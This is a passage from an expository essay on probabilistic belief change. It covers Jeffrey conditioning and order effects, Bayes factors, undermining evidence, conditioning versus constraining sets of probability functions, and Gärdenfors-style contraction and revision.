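In the left-hand column, raising the probability of *r* brings *h* to 0.77, and then setting *h* to 0.5 lowers *r* to 0.907. In the right-hand column, *h* already has a probability of 0.5, so the first update changes nothing and the second raises *h* to 0.77. Each update fixes the probabilities of its own cells but can change those of the other partition, so the final result keeps the probabilities set by the later update.

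Two updates commute if they give the same result in either order. Diaconis and Zabell proved that Jeffrey updates with fixed targets commute if and only if neither update changes the probabilities of the other's cells, a condition they called Jeffrey independence. This condition would hold if the reading and the hypothesis were independent, but then the researcher could not use the reading as evidence about the hypothesis.

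Order matters most when both reports concern the same partition. If one source puts *r* at 0.95 and another at 0.3, the researcher ends with whichever figure she heard last. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) suggests mixing the two distributions and updating once, and an equal mixture would put *r* at 0.625. If the two figures instead express ratios of 19 to 1 and 3 to 7, Pearl's method takes *r* from 0.5 to about 0.89 in either order.

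### Is this a defect?

Some philosophers have thought that a rule of learning should not depend on the order of the evidence. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, finds two assumptions behind this view. He accepts the first, that a person who learns the same things in a different order should reach the same final opinions. The second, which he calls "profoundly mistaken", is that learning the same thing means giving the cells the same new probabilities. Rudolf Carnap had already raised the problem in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A new probability reflects all of a person's evidence, old and new, so it cannot measure the contribution of the new evidence alone.

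The table shows this. In the left-hand column, setting *h* to 0.5 lowers it from 0.77, which requires evidence against *h* of about 3.3 to 1. In the right-hand column, setting *h* to 0.5 requires no evidence, so the two columns describe people who learned different things.

In 1978 Hartry Field showed how to separate the contribution of new evidence from that of the prior probabilities by rewriting Jeffrey's rule in terms of Bayes factors, the ratios of new odds to old odds. If the researcher applies the same two Bayes factors in the reverse order, *h* first falls to 0.23, which lowers *r* to about 0.34. The evidence for *r*, with a Bayes factor of 19, then raises *r* to 0.907 and *h* to 0.5, as in the left-hand column. The order makes no difference because she multiplies each world's probability by the same factors and rescales at the end.

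Field, however, described his numbers as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeated exposure to the same stimulus would then drive a probability towards 1, although another look at the same dim dial teaches a person very little. According to Wagner, this objection led philosophers to neglect Field's result. Marc Lange argued in 2000 that the order effect is no defect, since a person who reaches the same new probabilities from different starting points may have had different experiences. Wagner then restated Field's result without the claim about stimuli. For him, a Bayes factor represents what a person learned, and a second look that teaches nothing has a factor of 1. He proved that two Jeffrey updates commute if their Bayes factors are the same in both orders. The converse also holds if, for any two cells of one partition, some cell of the other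 overlaps both with positive probability. The researcher's four worlds meet this condition.

Jeffrey mistakenly proposed keeping fixed the ratio of each cell's new probability to its old probability, instead of the ratio of the odds. Probability ratios depend on the starting point, since a probability can double only if it was at most 0.5. In the left-hand column, the second update multiplies the probability of *h* by 0.65 and that of not-*h* by 2.17. Applying these factors to the original prior would produce probabilities that add up to 1.41. Wagner reports that Jeffrey found a remedy, rescaling the total to 1, but never published it.

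Wagner's defence is convincing within its limits, but it leaves the user to notice when a target probability has been carried over from one order to another. If Ann had learned of Bob's experience before noticing his English, she would have had to lower her probability from 4/5 to 4/11 rather than 1/8, and she could find the right figure only by asking how strong the English was as evidence on its own. Sometimes a person also wants the later figure to override the earlier one. Jacobs mentions a multi-agent system whose designers required each agent to replace its own opinion on a shared variable with that of the agent communicating with it.

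Bayes factors also make it easier to withdraw evidence. Suppose the first report raises *r* to 0.95, a separate experiment then favours *h* by 4 to 1, and the assistant later says that she looked at the wrong gauge. If the researcher resets *r* to 0.5, the probability of *h* becomes 0.72. The experiment alone would have raised *h* from 0.5 to 0.8 and *r* from 0.5 to 0.68, so both of the researcher's figures are too low. Dividing the odds on *r* by 19 instead removes only the report's effect and gives the correct ones. The researcher has to remember how strong the report was, but not what she believed before it.

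### When later information undermines the evidence

Information can also change how strongly a high reading supports the hypothesis. Suppose the researcher learns that the instrument was broken and that its readings had nothing to do with the hypothesis. P(h | r) should then fall from 0.8 to 0.5, so rigidity fails for the partition of *r* and not-*r*. An update on that partition could lower *h* to 0.5 only by lowering *r* to 0.5 as well, but a broken instrument can still show a high reading. She needs a model that includes the possibility of a broken instrument. If her prior in that model made *h* independent of the reading when the instrument is broken, conditioning on the fault gives the right answer.

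Jonathan Weisberg described a harder problem in 2009, in which the update goes wrong even though the model includes the undermining possibility. The philosophical debate is mostly about perception, as when something looks red and you later learn that your colour vision was unreliable, but the assistant's report has the same structure. Suppose there was an 8 per cent chance, independent of the reading, that she looked at the wrong gauge. The researcher hears her report and raises *r* to 0.95.

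| | Before the report | Updating on r and not-r | Updating on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, right gauge | 0.46 | 0.874 | 0.91 |
| r, wrong gauge | 0.04 | 0.076 | 0.04 |
| not-r, right gauge | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| not-r, wrong gauge | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| **Probability of r** | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Probability of r given wrong gauge** | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

In the middle column, learning that she looked at the wrong gauge leaves *r* at 0.95. Before the report, she was equally likely to have looked at the wrong gauge given *r* and given not-*r*. Jeffrey conditioning on that partition is rigid, meaning that it preserves both conditional probabilities, so they stay equal and the mistake remains independent of *r*. Ordinary conditioning on *r* has the same effect. Weisberg concluded that neither rule allows for a common way of losing a reason for a belief.

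Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition for which rigidity clearly fails. The report changes the probability of *r* and also makes the researcher's confidence in *r* depend on which gauge the assistant saw. According to *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022), a partition is suitable only if the probabilities of all the worlds within a cell change by the same factor. This test detects the error. In the right-hand column, "r, right gauge" has nearly doubled while "r, wrong gauge" has not changed, so the two cannot share a cell. With four cells, learning about the wrong gauge returns the probability of *r* to 0.5.

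Other replies find the mistake elsewhere. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, argues that undermining is no problem for people who apply conditioning properly, and defends ranking theory against the same charge. Someone who has acquired only a new opinion about *r*, with no view on where it came from, has no reason to connect it with a gauge. If she knows where it came from, she has learned more than a new weight for *r*. Miller argues that conditioning is only one part of the Bayesian account of perceptual learning, and that the other part need not preserve independence.

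These replies keep the rule consistent, but someone has to notice the possible underminers in advance and find weights for the finer cells. Pearl's method can help with the weights. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent reliable when reading the correct gauge and, when reading the wrong one, is equally likely to report a high reading whatever the correct gauge shows. Conditioning on the report then gives the figures in the right-hand column to two decimal places. If the researcher has no such estimates, she has to judge all four weights directly, which leaves little for Jeffrey's rule to calculate.

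Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, proposes changing the rule instead. He thinks Weisberg's problem arises because neither kind of conditioning covers evidence whose import depends on background theories, such as a theory about which gauge the assistant saw. His "holistic" rule does, and it includes ordinary conditioning as a special case. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, also looks beyond rigid updating. Someone who learns that a claim is true may also change her view of what makes it true. On learning that the reading was high, for instance, the researcher might come to suspect a stuck needle more. Yablo's "active conditioning" lets a learning event change both the probability of the claim and the probabilities, given the claim, of the different ways it could be true.

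### Changes of mind that follow neither rule

Sometimes a person changes her mind by thinking longer. The researcher might go over the physics of the instrument again and decide that a high reading supports the hypothesis less than she had assumed, so she lowers P(h | r) from 0.8 to 0.6. No message has arrived, and the probability of *r* hasn't changed. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes Jeffrey's objection to requiring certainties as part of a wider philosophy he called radical probabilism. Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of rational agents, develops this view to cover changes that are neither ordinary conditioning nor Jeffrey updates on a partition chosen in advance.

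Demski's argument depends on what a person can plan. If she knows beforehand how she would respond to learning a proposition with certainty, the betting argument for conditioning applies. If she knows how she would respond to a change in its probability that falls short of certainty, she should follow Jeffrey's rule. But if she has no plan, because she cannot foresee where her thinking will lead, arguments of this kind hardly constrain her next opinion.

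A person's opinions should still settle eventually, because if her probability for *h* swung between 0.3 and 0.7 for ever, a bookmaker could keep buying bets from her at a low price and selling them back at a high one. In Demski's view, she should trust her later beliefs if they result from a thought process she considers sound, but not if something has disrupted that process. This is reasonable, but it gives her far less guidance than a formula would, because she has to judge which processes are sound.

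Demski also points out that one can describe almost any change of mind as virtual evidence on a fine enough partition. With finitely many worlds, one divides each world's new probability by its old one and treats the results as likelihoods. This requires already having the new probabilities, so it does not help her decide what to think. It also cannot describe a change that raises a probability from 0.

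## Deciding between conditioning and adding a constraint

The rules described so far start from a single probability function, so the researcher needs an exact probability for every sentence, and often she has no basis for one. Voorbraak (1996), in *Probabilistic Belief Expansion and Conditioning*, argued that when opinions are less exact, there are two different ways of learning, which the standard theory does not distinguish.

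He asked which operation on probabilities corresponds to AGM expansion. He was not trying to recover from zero probability, and he set aside evidence that contradicts what the reasoner already accepts. But his answer requires the reasoner to keep her original opinions after learning from evidence, so she can return to them.

The usual answer to his question is conditioning, because it changes a person's full beliefs exactly as expansion does. Voorbraak thinks this agreement proves little. Belief sets omit so much that many different operations on probabilities have the same effect on them.

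### Ignorance and uncertainty

Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, not even whether it has heads on both sides, might also say 0.5 for lack of a better number. Both are uncertain how the coin will land, but the second is also ignorant of the probabilities. To capture this difference, Voorbraak represents a belief state as a non-empty set of probability functions. The person who knows that the coin is fair has a set with one member. The person who knows nothing has a set containing every possible function, with probabilities for heads from 0 to 1.

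The lower and upper probabilities of a sentence are the lowest and highest values that functions in the set give it. The reasoner fully believes a sentence if every function in the set gives it probability 1. Belief sets and single probability functions are both special cases. A researcher who accepts *r* and has no other opinions has the set of all functions with P(r) = 1, and the values these functions give *h* range from 0 to 1.

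### Two operations on a set

Let Π be the reasoner's set of functions and E the sentence she learns. Extended conditioning conditions each function in Π on E and discards those that gave E probability 0. Constraining keeps the functions that already gave E probability 1 and discards all the others:

- Π conditioned on E = {P(· | E) : P ∈ Π and P(E) > 0}
- Π constrained by E = {P ∈ Π : P(E) = 1}

Constraining also works with other statements about probabilities, such as "*r* has probability 0.95".

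If a researcher starts in complete ignorance, with every possible probability function, conditioning on *r* and constraining by *r* give the same result: all the functions that give *r* probability 1. From her actual prior, the results differ. Conditioning raises the probability of *h* to 0.8, while constraining leaves an empty set because her only function gave *r* a probability of 0.5. Constraining is useful only where the reasoner has left something open. Suppose she is sure that P(h | r) = 0.8 and P(h | not-r) = 0.2, but has no idea how often the reading is high. Adding the constraint that *r* has probability 0.95 then gives the four worlds the same probabilities as Jeffrey's rule did, and she doesn't have to change any opinion.

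There is a reason to concentrate on these two operations. Bas van Fraassen showed that, for single functions, two modest requirements leave conditioning as the only possible rule: the evidence must end up with probability 1, and describing the same situation in finer detail must not change the result. Grove and Halpern (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, found that many rules for sets meet both requirements, including one on which the reasoner forgets everything except the latest evidence. They therefore added four more:

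- Learning two things in turn has the same effect as learning their conjunction.
- Learning something already certain changes nothing.
- The result for a set combines the results for its members.
- Updating a single function yields at most one function. (A limit on how far an update can raise a probability would also do.)

Conditioning and constraining are the only rules that meet all six requirements. To single out conditioning, Grove and Halpern need a further requirement, that updating should at least sometimes leave a non-empty set even when no function in the original set gave the evidence probability 1. They admit that their additions are less compelling than van Fraassen's requirements. They also think that other rules may suit some purposes, such as conditioning only the functions that gave the evidence the highest probability.

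### Three arguments that constraining is expansion

Voorbraak's main argument is that expansion never removes an opinion, whereas conditioning can. Before the report, the researcher accepts that *h* has probability 0.5. After conditioning on *r*, she accepts that it has probability 0.8, so she has given up an opinion even though *r* was consistent with everything she believed. Constraining cannot remove an opinion, because every function that remains was already in the set, and anything true of the whole set is true of those that remain. Voorbraak shows that constraining amounts to adding a sentence to a theory about probabilities and drawing the consequences, which is AGM expansion applied to sentences about probabilities instead of sentences about readings.

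How much this proves depends on whether opinions about probabilities count as beliefs. Gärdenfors treated conditioning as expansion by looking at the propositions with probability 1, and conditioning removes none of those. But a theory of degrees of belief can hardly exclude the degrees from what the reasoner thinks.

Another argument is that expansion makes a person less ignorant, and constraining can only narrow the gap between a sentence's lower and upper probabilities, whereas conditioning can widen it. In one of Voorbraak's examples, the reasoner knows only the probability of "p and q", say 0.4, and that "p and not-q" has probability 0. So p has a probability of exactly 0.4. If she conditions on q, the probability of p becomes 0.4 / P(q), which can be anything from 0.4 to 1 because P(q) could have been anything in that range.

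Conditioning is best at reducing uncertainty. In *Partial Probability*, Voorbraak (1999) measures uncertainty by the entropy of the most evenly spread probability function in the set, and ignorance by the average gap between upper and lower probabilities. On these measures, conditioning can always reduce uncertainty if any remains, while constraining has no effect once the set contains a single function. He calls the measures provisional and claims only a tendency, since either operation can take a reasoner from complete ignorance to complete certainty.

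The remaining argument is about learning in stages. In AGM theory, a person who starts with no beliefs can reach any belief set by a series of expansions, keeping at each step what she learned before. Ordinary conditioning can't reach every probability function this way. If p is the only basic sentence and its probability starts at 0.5, conditioning on p, not-p or a tautology gives it a probability of 1, 0 or 0.5, so it can never reach 0.1. Jeffrey's rule can reach almost any function, but a later update can change the probabilities that an earlier one set. Voorbraak illustrates this with four equally probable worlds.

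| | p and q | p and not-q | not-p and q | not-p and not-q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Give "p and q" weight 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Then give p weight 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two instructions are compatible, since p and "p and q" can both have probability 0.5 if "p and not-q" has probability 0. But the second update lowers the probability of "p and q" to 0.375. Minimising cross-entropy at each step gives the same figures. A reasoner who starts with every possible probability function and adds the two constraints keeps both values at 0.5, and leaves open how the other 0.5 divides between the two not-p worlds.

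A defender of cross-entropy can reply that the reasoner should have imposed both constraints on her starting function together. That gives 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which satisfies both. But she can do this only if she still has the starting function and a list of the constraints. If the first 0.5 was a known frequency, she should preserve it, but if it only recorded how convinced she was at the time, later evidence may properly change it, as Wagner argued about the order of Jeffrey updates.

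### The three assassins

A reasoner still has to decide whether to condition or add a constraint. Voorbraak examines this choice using an example from Philippe Smets. Big Boss has ordered one of three assassins, Peter, Paul and Mary, to kill Mr Jones. He tossed a fair coin to choose between a man and a woman, with heads meaning a man. Nobody knows how he would have chosen between the two men. You then learn that Peter was at a police station being questioned about another crime when the murder took place.

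Let a be the probability that Big Boss would pick Peter if the coin landed heads. Before the alibi, Peter has probability a/2, Paul (1 − a)/2 and Mary 1/2. Conditioning on Peter's innocence gives:

P(Mary | not Peter) = (1/2) / (1 − a/2) = 1 / (2 − a)

| Method | Paul | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Condition a single function with a = 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Constrain the set of functions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Condition the set of functions | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |

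A strict Bayesian needs a single function and will probably treat the two men alike, which makes Mary twice as likely as Paul, but nothing in the story supports that choice of a. Constraining keeps only the functions that already gave Peter probability 0, those with a = 0. This treats the alibi as proof that Big Boss would never have picked Peter, but it shows only where Peter was that evening. Smets nevertheless defended this answer, which Dempster-Shafer theory also gives. That theory is an alternative to probability theory that can assign weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin defended the range from 1/2 to 1, and Voorbraak agrees with them. The more likely Big Boss was to pick Peter after heads, the more strongly the alibi counts against heads, and nobody knows how likely that was.

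Suppose that instead of the alibi, you get a report from an undercover agent that Big Boss had decided to use Paul if the coin landed heads. This also rules out Peter, but now a = 0 is exactly what you have learned, so constraining is correct, and Paul and Mary are equally likely.

### Constraints come first

Voorbraak concludes from these cases that we should add general information, which bears on the prior probabilities, as a constraint on the set, and condition the set on specific information, which bears on the case at hand. He takes the distinction from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, and thinks that most evidence is specific. General information can still be worth looking for. After the alibi, a chief of police knows that he should assign at least as many detectives to Mary as to Paul, but to decide how many more, he would have to find out how Big Boss chose between the men.

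Order can matter when you combine a constraint with a conditioning, though not when you combine two constraints or two conditionings. Suppose you know about the alibi and then read a reliable report that Big Boss would have tossed a second fair coin to choose between Peter and Paul. If you have already conditioned the set on the alibi, Peter has probability 0. The new constraint makes Paul as likely as Peter, so Paul must also have probability 0, and you become certain that Mary did it. If you had instead used the alibi as a constraint, Paul would have probability 1/2, and no function in the set could satisfy the new constraint.

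The report describes the probabilities before the alibi, so the reasoner should return to the original set, add the constraint, and condition on the alibi again. The probability of Mary's guilt is then 2/3. Constraints must be applied before conditioning even when they are learned afterwards, so the reasoner must keep her original state when she conditions.

Voorbraak admits that general and specific information are hard to distinguish precisely. Dubois and Prade describe general information as background knowledge about a class of situations, but Big Boss's plan concerned a single murder. It seems better to say that general information is about the process that produced the outcome and specific information is about the outcome itself.

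Even so, you can treat a process as one more fact. Suppose you think that Big Boss had one of three plans in case of heads, each with probability 1/3: use Peter, use Paul, or toss a second coin. If your worlds specify the plan as well as the killer, you can condition on everything you learn, without constraints. Learning that the plan was to use Paul leaves the probability of Mary at 1/2. Learning about the alibi and the second coin, in either order, raises it to 2/3. Learning only about the alibi also raises it to 2/3, and raises the probability that the plan was to use Paul from 1/3 to 4/9. So whether information calls for a constraint depends partly on what the worlds in the model specify. The richer model has the same drawback as the one that included the assistant's reports: it requires a prior over the plans, and you used sets because you had no basis for one.

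Conditioning on specific information can also go wrong. If Peter's alibi came from an informant who always clears one innocent man, conditioning on Peter's innocence alone could fail for the same reason as in the three prisoners problem, and using sets of functions would not help.

Some information fits neither description well. News that the instrument was broken concerns one instrument on one occasion, but it changes how strongly a high reading supports *h*, as general information does. The researcher's prior makes *h* and *r* dependent, so if she used the news as a constraint requiring them to be independent, no probability function would remain. Voorbraak notes in *Partial Probability* that adding an inconsistent constraint produces an empty set. He says that an operation with a more useful result would be a revision, but he does not develop one.

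### Keeping evidence apart from the prior

*Partial Probability* describes a belief state that follows the rule. Voorbraak gives it four parts: a set of worlds, constraints the reasoner has good evidence for, constraints she merely assumes, and specific evidence. His example is a robot that can recharge its battery in either of two rooms. The robot knows room 1's door is open at least 40 per cent of the time, which is a constraint. If it cannot decide otherwise, it may assume that the door is sometimes open and sometimes closed. Its current sensor readings of the doors are specific evidence.

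The robot should store the constraints themselves, because summaries of them can lose information. Suppose one source says that one of two doors is twice as likely to be open as the other, without saying which, and another says that door 1 is more likely to be open than door 2. Together, these reports imply that door 1 is twice as likely to be open as door 2. But some theories require a set of probability functions to include every mixture of its members. If the robot adds these mixtures after hearing from the first source, it can no longer draw that conclusion when it hears from the second.

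The separate record of specific evidence is the part most useful for backtracking, although Voorbraak remarks that it may look redundant because one could store the conditioned functions instead. Suppose the researcher stores her prior and the evidence *r* separately, and calculates from them her current probability for *h*, which is 0.8. If the assistant says that the reading was not high, the researcher replaces *r* with not-*r* and recalculates, getting 0.2. If the assistant says that she looked at the wrong gauge, the researcher deletes *r* and gets 0.5. The colleague with the different prior correctly gets 0.5 in both cases.

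Conditioning and constraining are still irreversible. If every function in a set gives a proposition probability 0, every function will still do so after either operation. The researcher can recover because her zeros are only in the calculated result, which she can discard. Voorbraak's version also needs a small amendment. It stores all the specific evidence as a single proposition, so if the researcher had learned *r* from the assistant and *h* from a separate experiment, her record would contain only "*r* and *h*", and she could not delete one without knowing how it had arrived. She needs a list of separate items, much like the belief bases described earlier. She also has to decide which item to give up, and the rule about constraints and conditioning does not help with that.

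### Testing conditioning against the AGM postulates

*Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* (Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos, 2025) examines which AGM postulates conditioning satisfies when opinions can be imprecise. It describes a person's opinions by the gambles she accepts. A gamble assigns a payoff to each world, and she may accept it, reject it or leave it unresolved. She finds a gamble desirable if she accepts it and would refuse to give it away. She must accept every gamble that cannot lose and the sum of any two gambles she accepts. Any set of probability functions yields such a model if she accepts the gambles whose expected payoff is at least 0 according to every function in the set.

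Under one rule, an agent who learns E accepts a gamble if she previously accepted the version of it that pays nothing when E is false. With exact probabilities, this is ordinary conditioning. If she instead expands by E, she keeps every gamble she accepted before, becomes indifferent to payoffs in worlds where E is false, and accepts whatever follows. In terms of sets of functions, expansion adds a constraint.

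Coussement and colleagues prove that their rule satisfies closure, success, inclusion, consistency and superexpansion. They set extensionality aside because each event corresponds to only one input in their framework. The rule violates vacuity and subexpansion, the two postulates that require a reasoner to keep all her beliefs when new information is consistent with them.

Their counterexample to vacuity has four outcomes, which can stand for the four worlds of the instrument example. Suppose the researcher accepts a bet that wins a dollar if *h* is true and loses a dollar if it is false, and has no other opinions. Her set then contains every probability function that gives *h* at least 0.5. One of them divides the probability equally between "*r* and not-*h*" and "not-*r* and *h*". Conditioning on *r* reduces the probability of *h* to 0 in that function but leaves it at 1 in others, so after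 she learns *r*, her probability for *h* could be anything from 0 to 1, and she no longer accepts the bet. Vacuity requires her to keep accepting the bet, because *r* was consistent with her opinions, and adding *r* as a constraint would have let her do so.

Learning not-*r* would have had the same effect. Statisticians call it dilation when the reasoner's probability for some proposition becomes less precise whichever cell of a partition she learns is true. The researcher can foresee that she will lose her present opinion about *h* if she looks at the gauge, whatever it shows. The assassins case is milder because, although the alibi widens Mary's probability from exactly 1/2 to a range, learning that Peter was guilty would have set it to 0.

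Coussement and colleagues say that one can respond either by denying that vacuity and subexpansion are always compelling, or by concluding that their form of conditioning is not a reasonable way to revise beliefs. People who find dilation unreasonable will prefer the second response. The assassins case is a reason to prefer the first, at least where the information is specific. Before the alibi, you would have accepted a bet on or against Mary at even odds. The alibi is consistent with that, because Big Boss might have intended all along to use Paul. Vacuity therefore requires you to keep the probability of Mary at 1/2, as constraining did, which is a bad response to an alibi. But vacuity gives the right answer for the agent's report that Big Boss had decided on Paul. It seems to be a sound requirement on adding constraints, which is a different operation from conditioning.

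All the postulates that Coussement and colleagues test hold for two special kinds of model, plain belief sets and models that give exact probabilities conditional on every possible event, even those with probability 0 (a later section explains how). But vacuity constrains models with exact probabilities very little. An event is consistent with such a model, in the sense that expansion requires, only if it already has probability 1 given everything compatible with it, so expansion can add almost nothing.

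Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos (2025) found in *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* that conditioning satisfies all eight postulates in an earlier and narrower framework, for a similar reason. In that framework, a person automatically desires any gamble that cannot lose and might win. This includes a gamble that pays only if *r* is false, which becomes worthless when she learns *r*. Expansion by any informative event therefore leads to a contradiction, so vacuity never applies. The framework's form of contraction keeps the gambles that the person accepts now and would still accept on learning that the event was false. It satisfies the six basic contraction postulates, including recovery, but an opinion can survive contraction by each of two events separately and not by their conjunction.

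The later framework also covers evidence that contradicts the model, which Voorbraak had left aside. If a person cannot condition on an event that is nevertheless possible, she drops all her previous opinions and accepts only the event and what follows from it. A researcher who has conditioned on *r* can therefore accept not-*r* without inconsistency, but her probability for *h* may then be anything from 0 to 1. Coussement and colleagues acknowledge that this is drastic and other rules could preserve more. If she had kept a record of her prior, she could have conditioned it on not-*r* and obtained a probability of 0.2 for *h*.

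## Removing a certainty from a probability function

Coussement and colleagues' rule lets a reasoner accept evidence she had ruled out, but only by dropping all her earlier opinions. Gärdenfors had looked for a way to keep more of them. In *The dynamics of belief* (1986) he proposed postulates for removing a full belief from a single probability function, and for replacing a full belief with its negation. He developed these postulates in his book *Knowledge in Flux* (1988).

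In *Belief Revision and Relevance* (1991), Gärdenfors describes the AGM changes in terms of probability. Expansion raises the probability of a sentence from a value between 0 and 1 to 1 itself, contraction lowers it from 1 to a value between 0 and 1, and revision raises it from 0 to 1. He uses ordinary conditioning for expansion, a choice Voorbraak later disputed. He has no comparable formula for contraction or revision, and in 1986 he described his attempts at one as less conclusive than his postulates.

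### The postulates

Let P * A be the result of revising P by A, where A is any sentence that could be true. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *On Probabilistic Representation of Nonprobabilistic Belief Revision* (1989), state Gärdenfors's requirements as follows:

- P * A gives A probability 1.
- If P(A) > 0, then P * A is P conditioned on A.
- If A and B are equivalent, then P * A = P * B.
- If P * A gives B a positive probability, then P * (A and B) is P * A conditioned on B.

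These requirements place few constraints on the case that matters most here, where A is possible but has probability 0. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, calls this case the critical zone. Revision is just conditioning outside this zone, but within it P * A can be any function that gives A probability 1, as long as revisions by different sentences jointly satisfy the last requirement.

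For contraction, Gärdenfors has five postulates. P ÷ A is the result of contracting P by A.

| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Success | P ÷ A gives A a probability below 1, unless A is a logical truth. |
| Extensionality | If A and B are equivalent, then P ÷ A = P ÷ B. |
| Vacuity | If P(A) < 1, then P ÷ A = P. |
| Recovery | If P(A) = 1, then conditioning P ÷ A on A gives back P. |
| Conjunction | If P ÷ (A and B) gives not-A a positive probability, then conditioning it on not-A gives the same function as conditioning P ÷ A on not-A. |

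Recovery makes contraction what Gärdenfors calls "backwards" conditionalization. The conjunction postulate extends this idea to the worlds that regain positive probability. Suppose the researcher is certain of both *r* and *h*. Withdrawing either *r* or "r and h" might make the two not-*r* worlds possible again. If both changes do, the two worlds must have the same relative probabilities after either one.

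Contraction and revision determine each other, as in AGM theory. To revise by A, the reasoner contracts by not-A and then conditions on A. To get contraction from revision, start from the fact that any probability is a weighted average of the probabilities given A and given not-A. By recovery, P ÷ A conditioned on A is P. By the definition of revision just given, P ÷ A conditioned on not-A is P * not-A. If ε is the probability that P ÷ A gives to A, then:

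P ÷ A = ε × P + (1 − ε) × (P * not-A)

The contracted function is a mixture of the present function and its revision by the negation of the sentence being removed. This is the probabilistic form of the Harper identity, since a sentence has probability 1 in the mixture only if it has probability 1 in both functions.

### Restoring the researcher's prior

After conditioning on *r*, the researcher's probabilities for the four worlds are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. Suppose revising by not-*r* instead would give them probabilities of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and she mixes the two functions equally.

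| World | Present function | Revision by not-r | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| r and h | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| r and not-h | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| not-r and h | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| not-r and not-h | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Probability of h** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The mixture is her original prior, so revision and contraction give the two figures she wanted for *h*, 0.2 and 0.5. Unlike Jeffrey's rule, they do this after she has become certain of *r*.

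But she cannot calculate either the second function or the weight of 0.5 from her present probabilities. For example, three people might have conditioned on *r* and now assign the same probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0.

| Person | Prior | Function to mix in | Weight on present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Colleague | 0.4, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
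| Someone who expected fewer high readings | 0.24, 0.06, 0.14, 0.56 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3 |

The missing information is in the priors. The function to mix in is the prior conditioned on not-*r*, and the weight is the prior probability of *r*.

The researcher also cannot memorise one weight for *r*, because the right weight can depend on what else she has learned. Suppose a separate experiment has since established *h*, so that she is certain of "r and h". If the assistant now says that she looked at the wrong gauge, she should hold the opinions that the experiment alone would have produced. Conditioning her prior on *h* gives "r and h" a probability of 0.8 and "not-r and h" 0.2, so the right weight for *r* is 0.8.

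If she had instead accepted both *r* and *h* on the assistant's word, she should return to her prior. Contracting by *r* cannot restore it, because recovery keeps "r and not-h" excluded, as it does in AGM theory. She would have to contract by "r and h", with a weight of 0.4. Anyone making such a change therefore has to know which of their beliefs rested on which report.

### Attempts to fix the mixing weight

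Gärdenfors does not think rationality alone determines a contraction. He leaves the weight as a parameter and appeals to practical considerations, including an order of "epistemic entrenchment", which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the person is to give them up.

Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues try to calculate the weight in *Probabilistic Belief Contraction Using Argumentation* (2015). They start from Gärdenfors's suggestion that it measures how close the reasoner stays to her old beliefs. At 1 she changes nothing, and at 0 she adopts the opposite belief. They imagine a debate in which one side defends the belief using the present function and the other attacks it using the revised one. An argument is a consistent set of premises that implies the conclusion, and its strength is the probability that all its premises are true. The weight depends on which side has the stronger arguments or,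 if their best arguments tie, more of them.

This will not reliably undo a mistaken update, though it might be a reasonable way to settle a disagreement. The researcher and the person who expected fewer high readings have the same present function and the same revised function, so they would have the same debate and get the same weight, even though one needs 0.5 and the other 0.3. Chhogyal and colleagues also assume that another mechanism has already supplied the revised function.

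In *Probabilistic Belief Contraction*, Ramer, Nayak and Ramachandran (2012) attribute the neglect of the subject to the difficulty of reversing Bayesian conditioning. They study "indifferent contraction", a method of Ramer's that uses the principle of maximum entropy, and show that it is a probabilistic version of full meet contraction. The AGM form of full meet contraction makes no distinctions among the excluded worlds. That would suit the colleague, whose prior gave the two not-*r* worlds equal probability, but not the researcher.

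Olsson, in *Can Information Theory Help Us Remove Outdated Beliefs?* (1995), proposes an additional postulate instead of a formula. He measures uncertainty by entropy and requires every genuine contraction to increase it. Suppose a person gives two worlds probability 1/2 each and a third 0, and then withdraws her belief that the third is not the actual one. Gärdenfors's postulates allow her to move to 1/16, 1/16 and 14/16, which gives her a stronger opinion than before, although she has only given up a belief. Olsson's postulate rules this out because entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.67.

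Olsson's postulate can prevent a person from correcting a mistake, although it sounds sensible. For example, a detective might be 90 per cent sure that Carl committed a crime and give Anna and Ben 5 per cent each. A witness clears Carl, which leaves Anna and Ben at 50 per cent each, and then admits to having lied. If the lie is no evidence either way, the detective should return to the original probabilities. That lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.57, so the postulate forbids it. In the instrument example, however, the postulate allows every weight between 0 and 1, because the present function and the revised one have the same entropy and every mixture of the two has more.

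### The non-uniqueness problem

Gärdenfors also used probabilistic revision to interpret the AGM theory of belief sets. After a person's probability function is revised by A, their new belief set consists of the sentences that have probability 1. He proved that belief sets revised in this way satisfy the AGM postulates.

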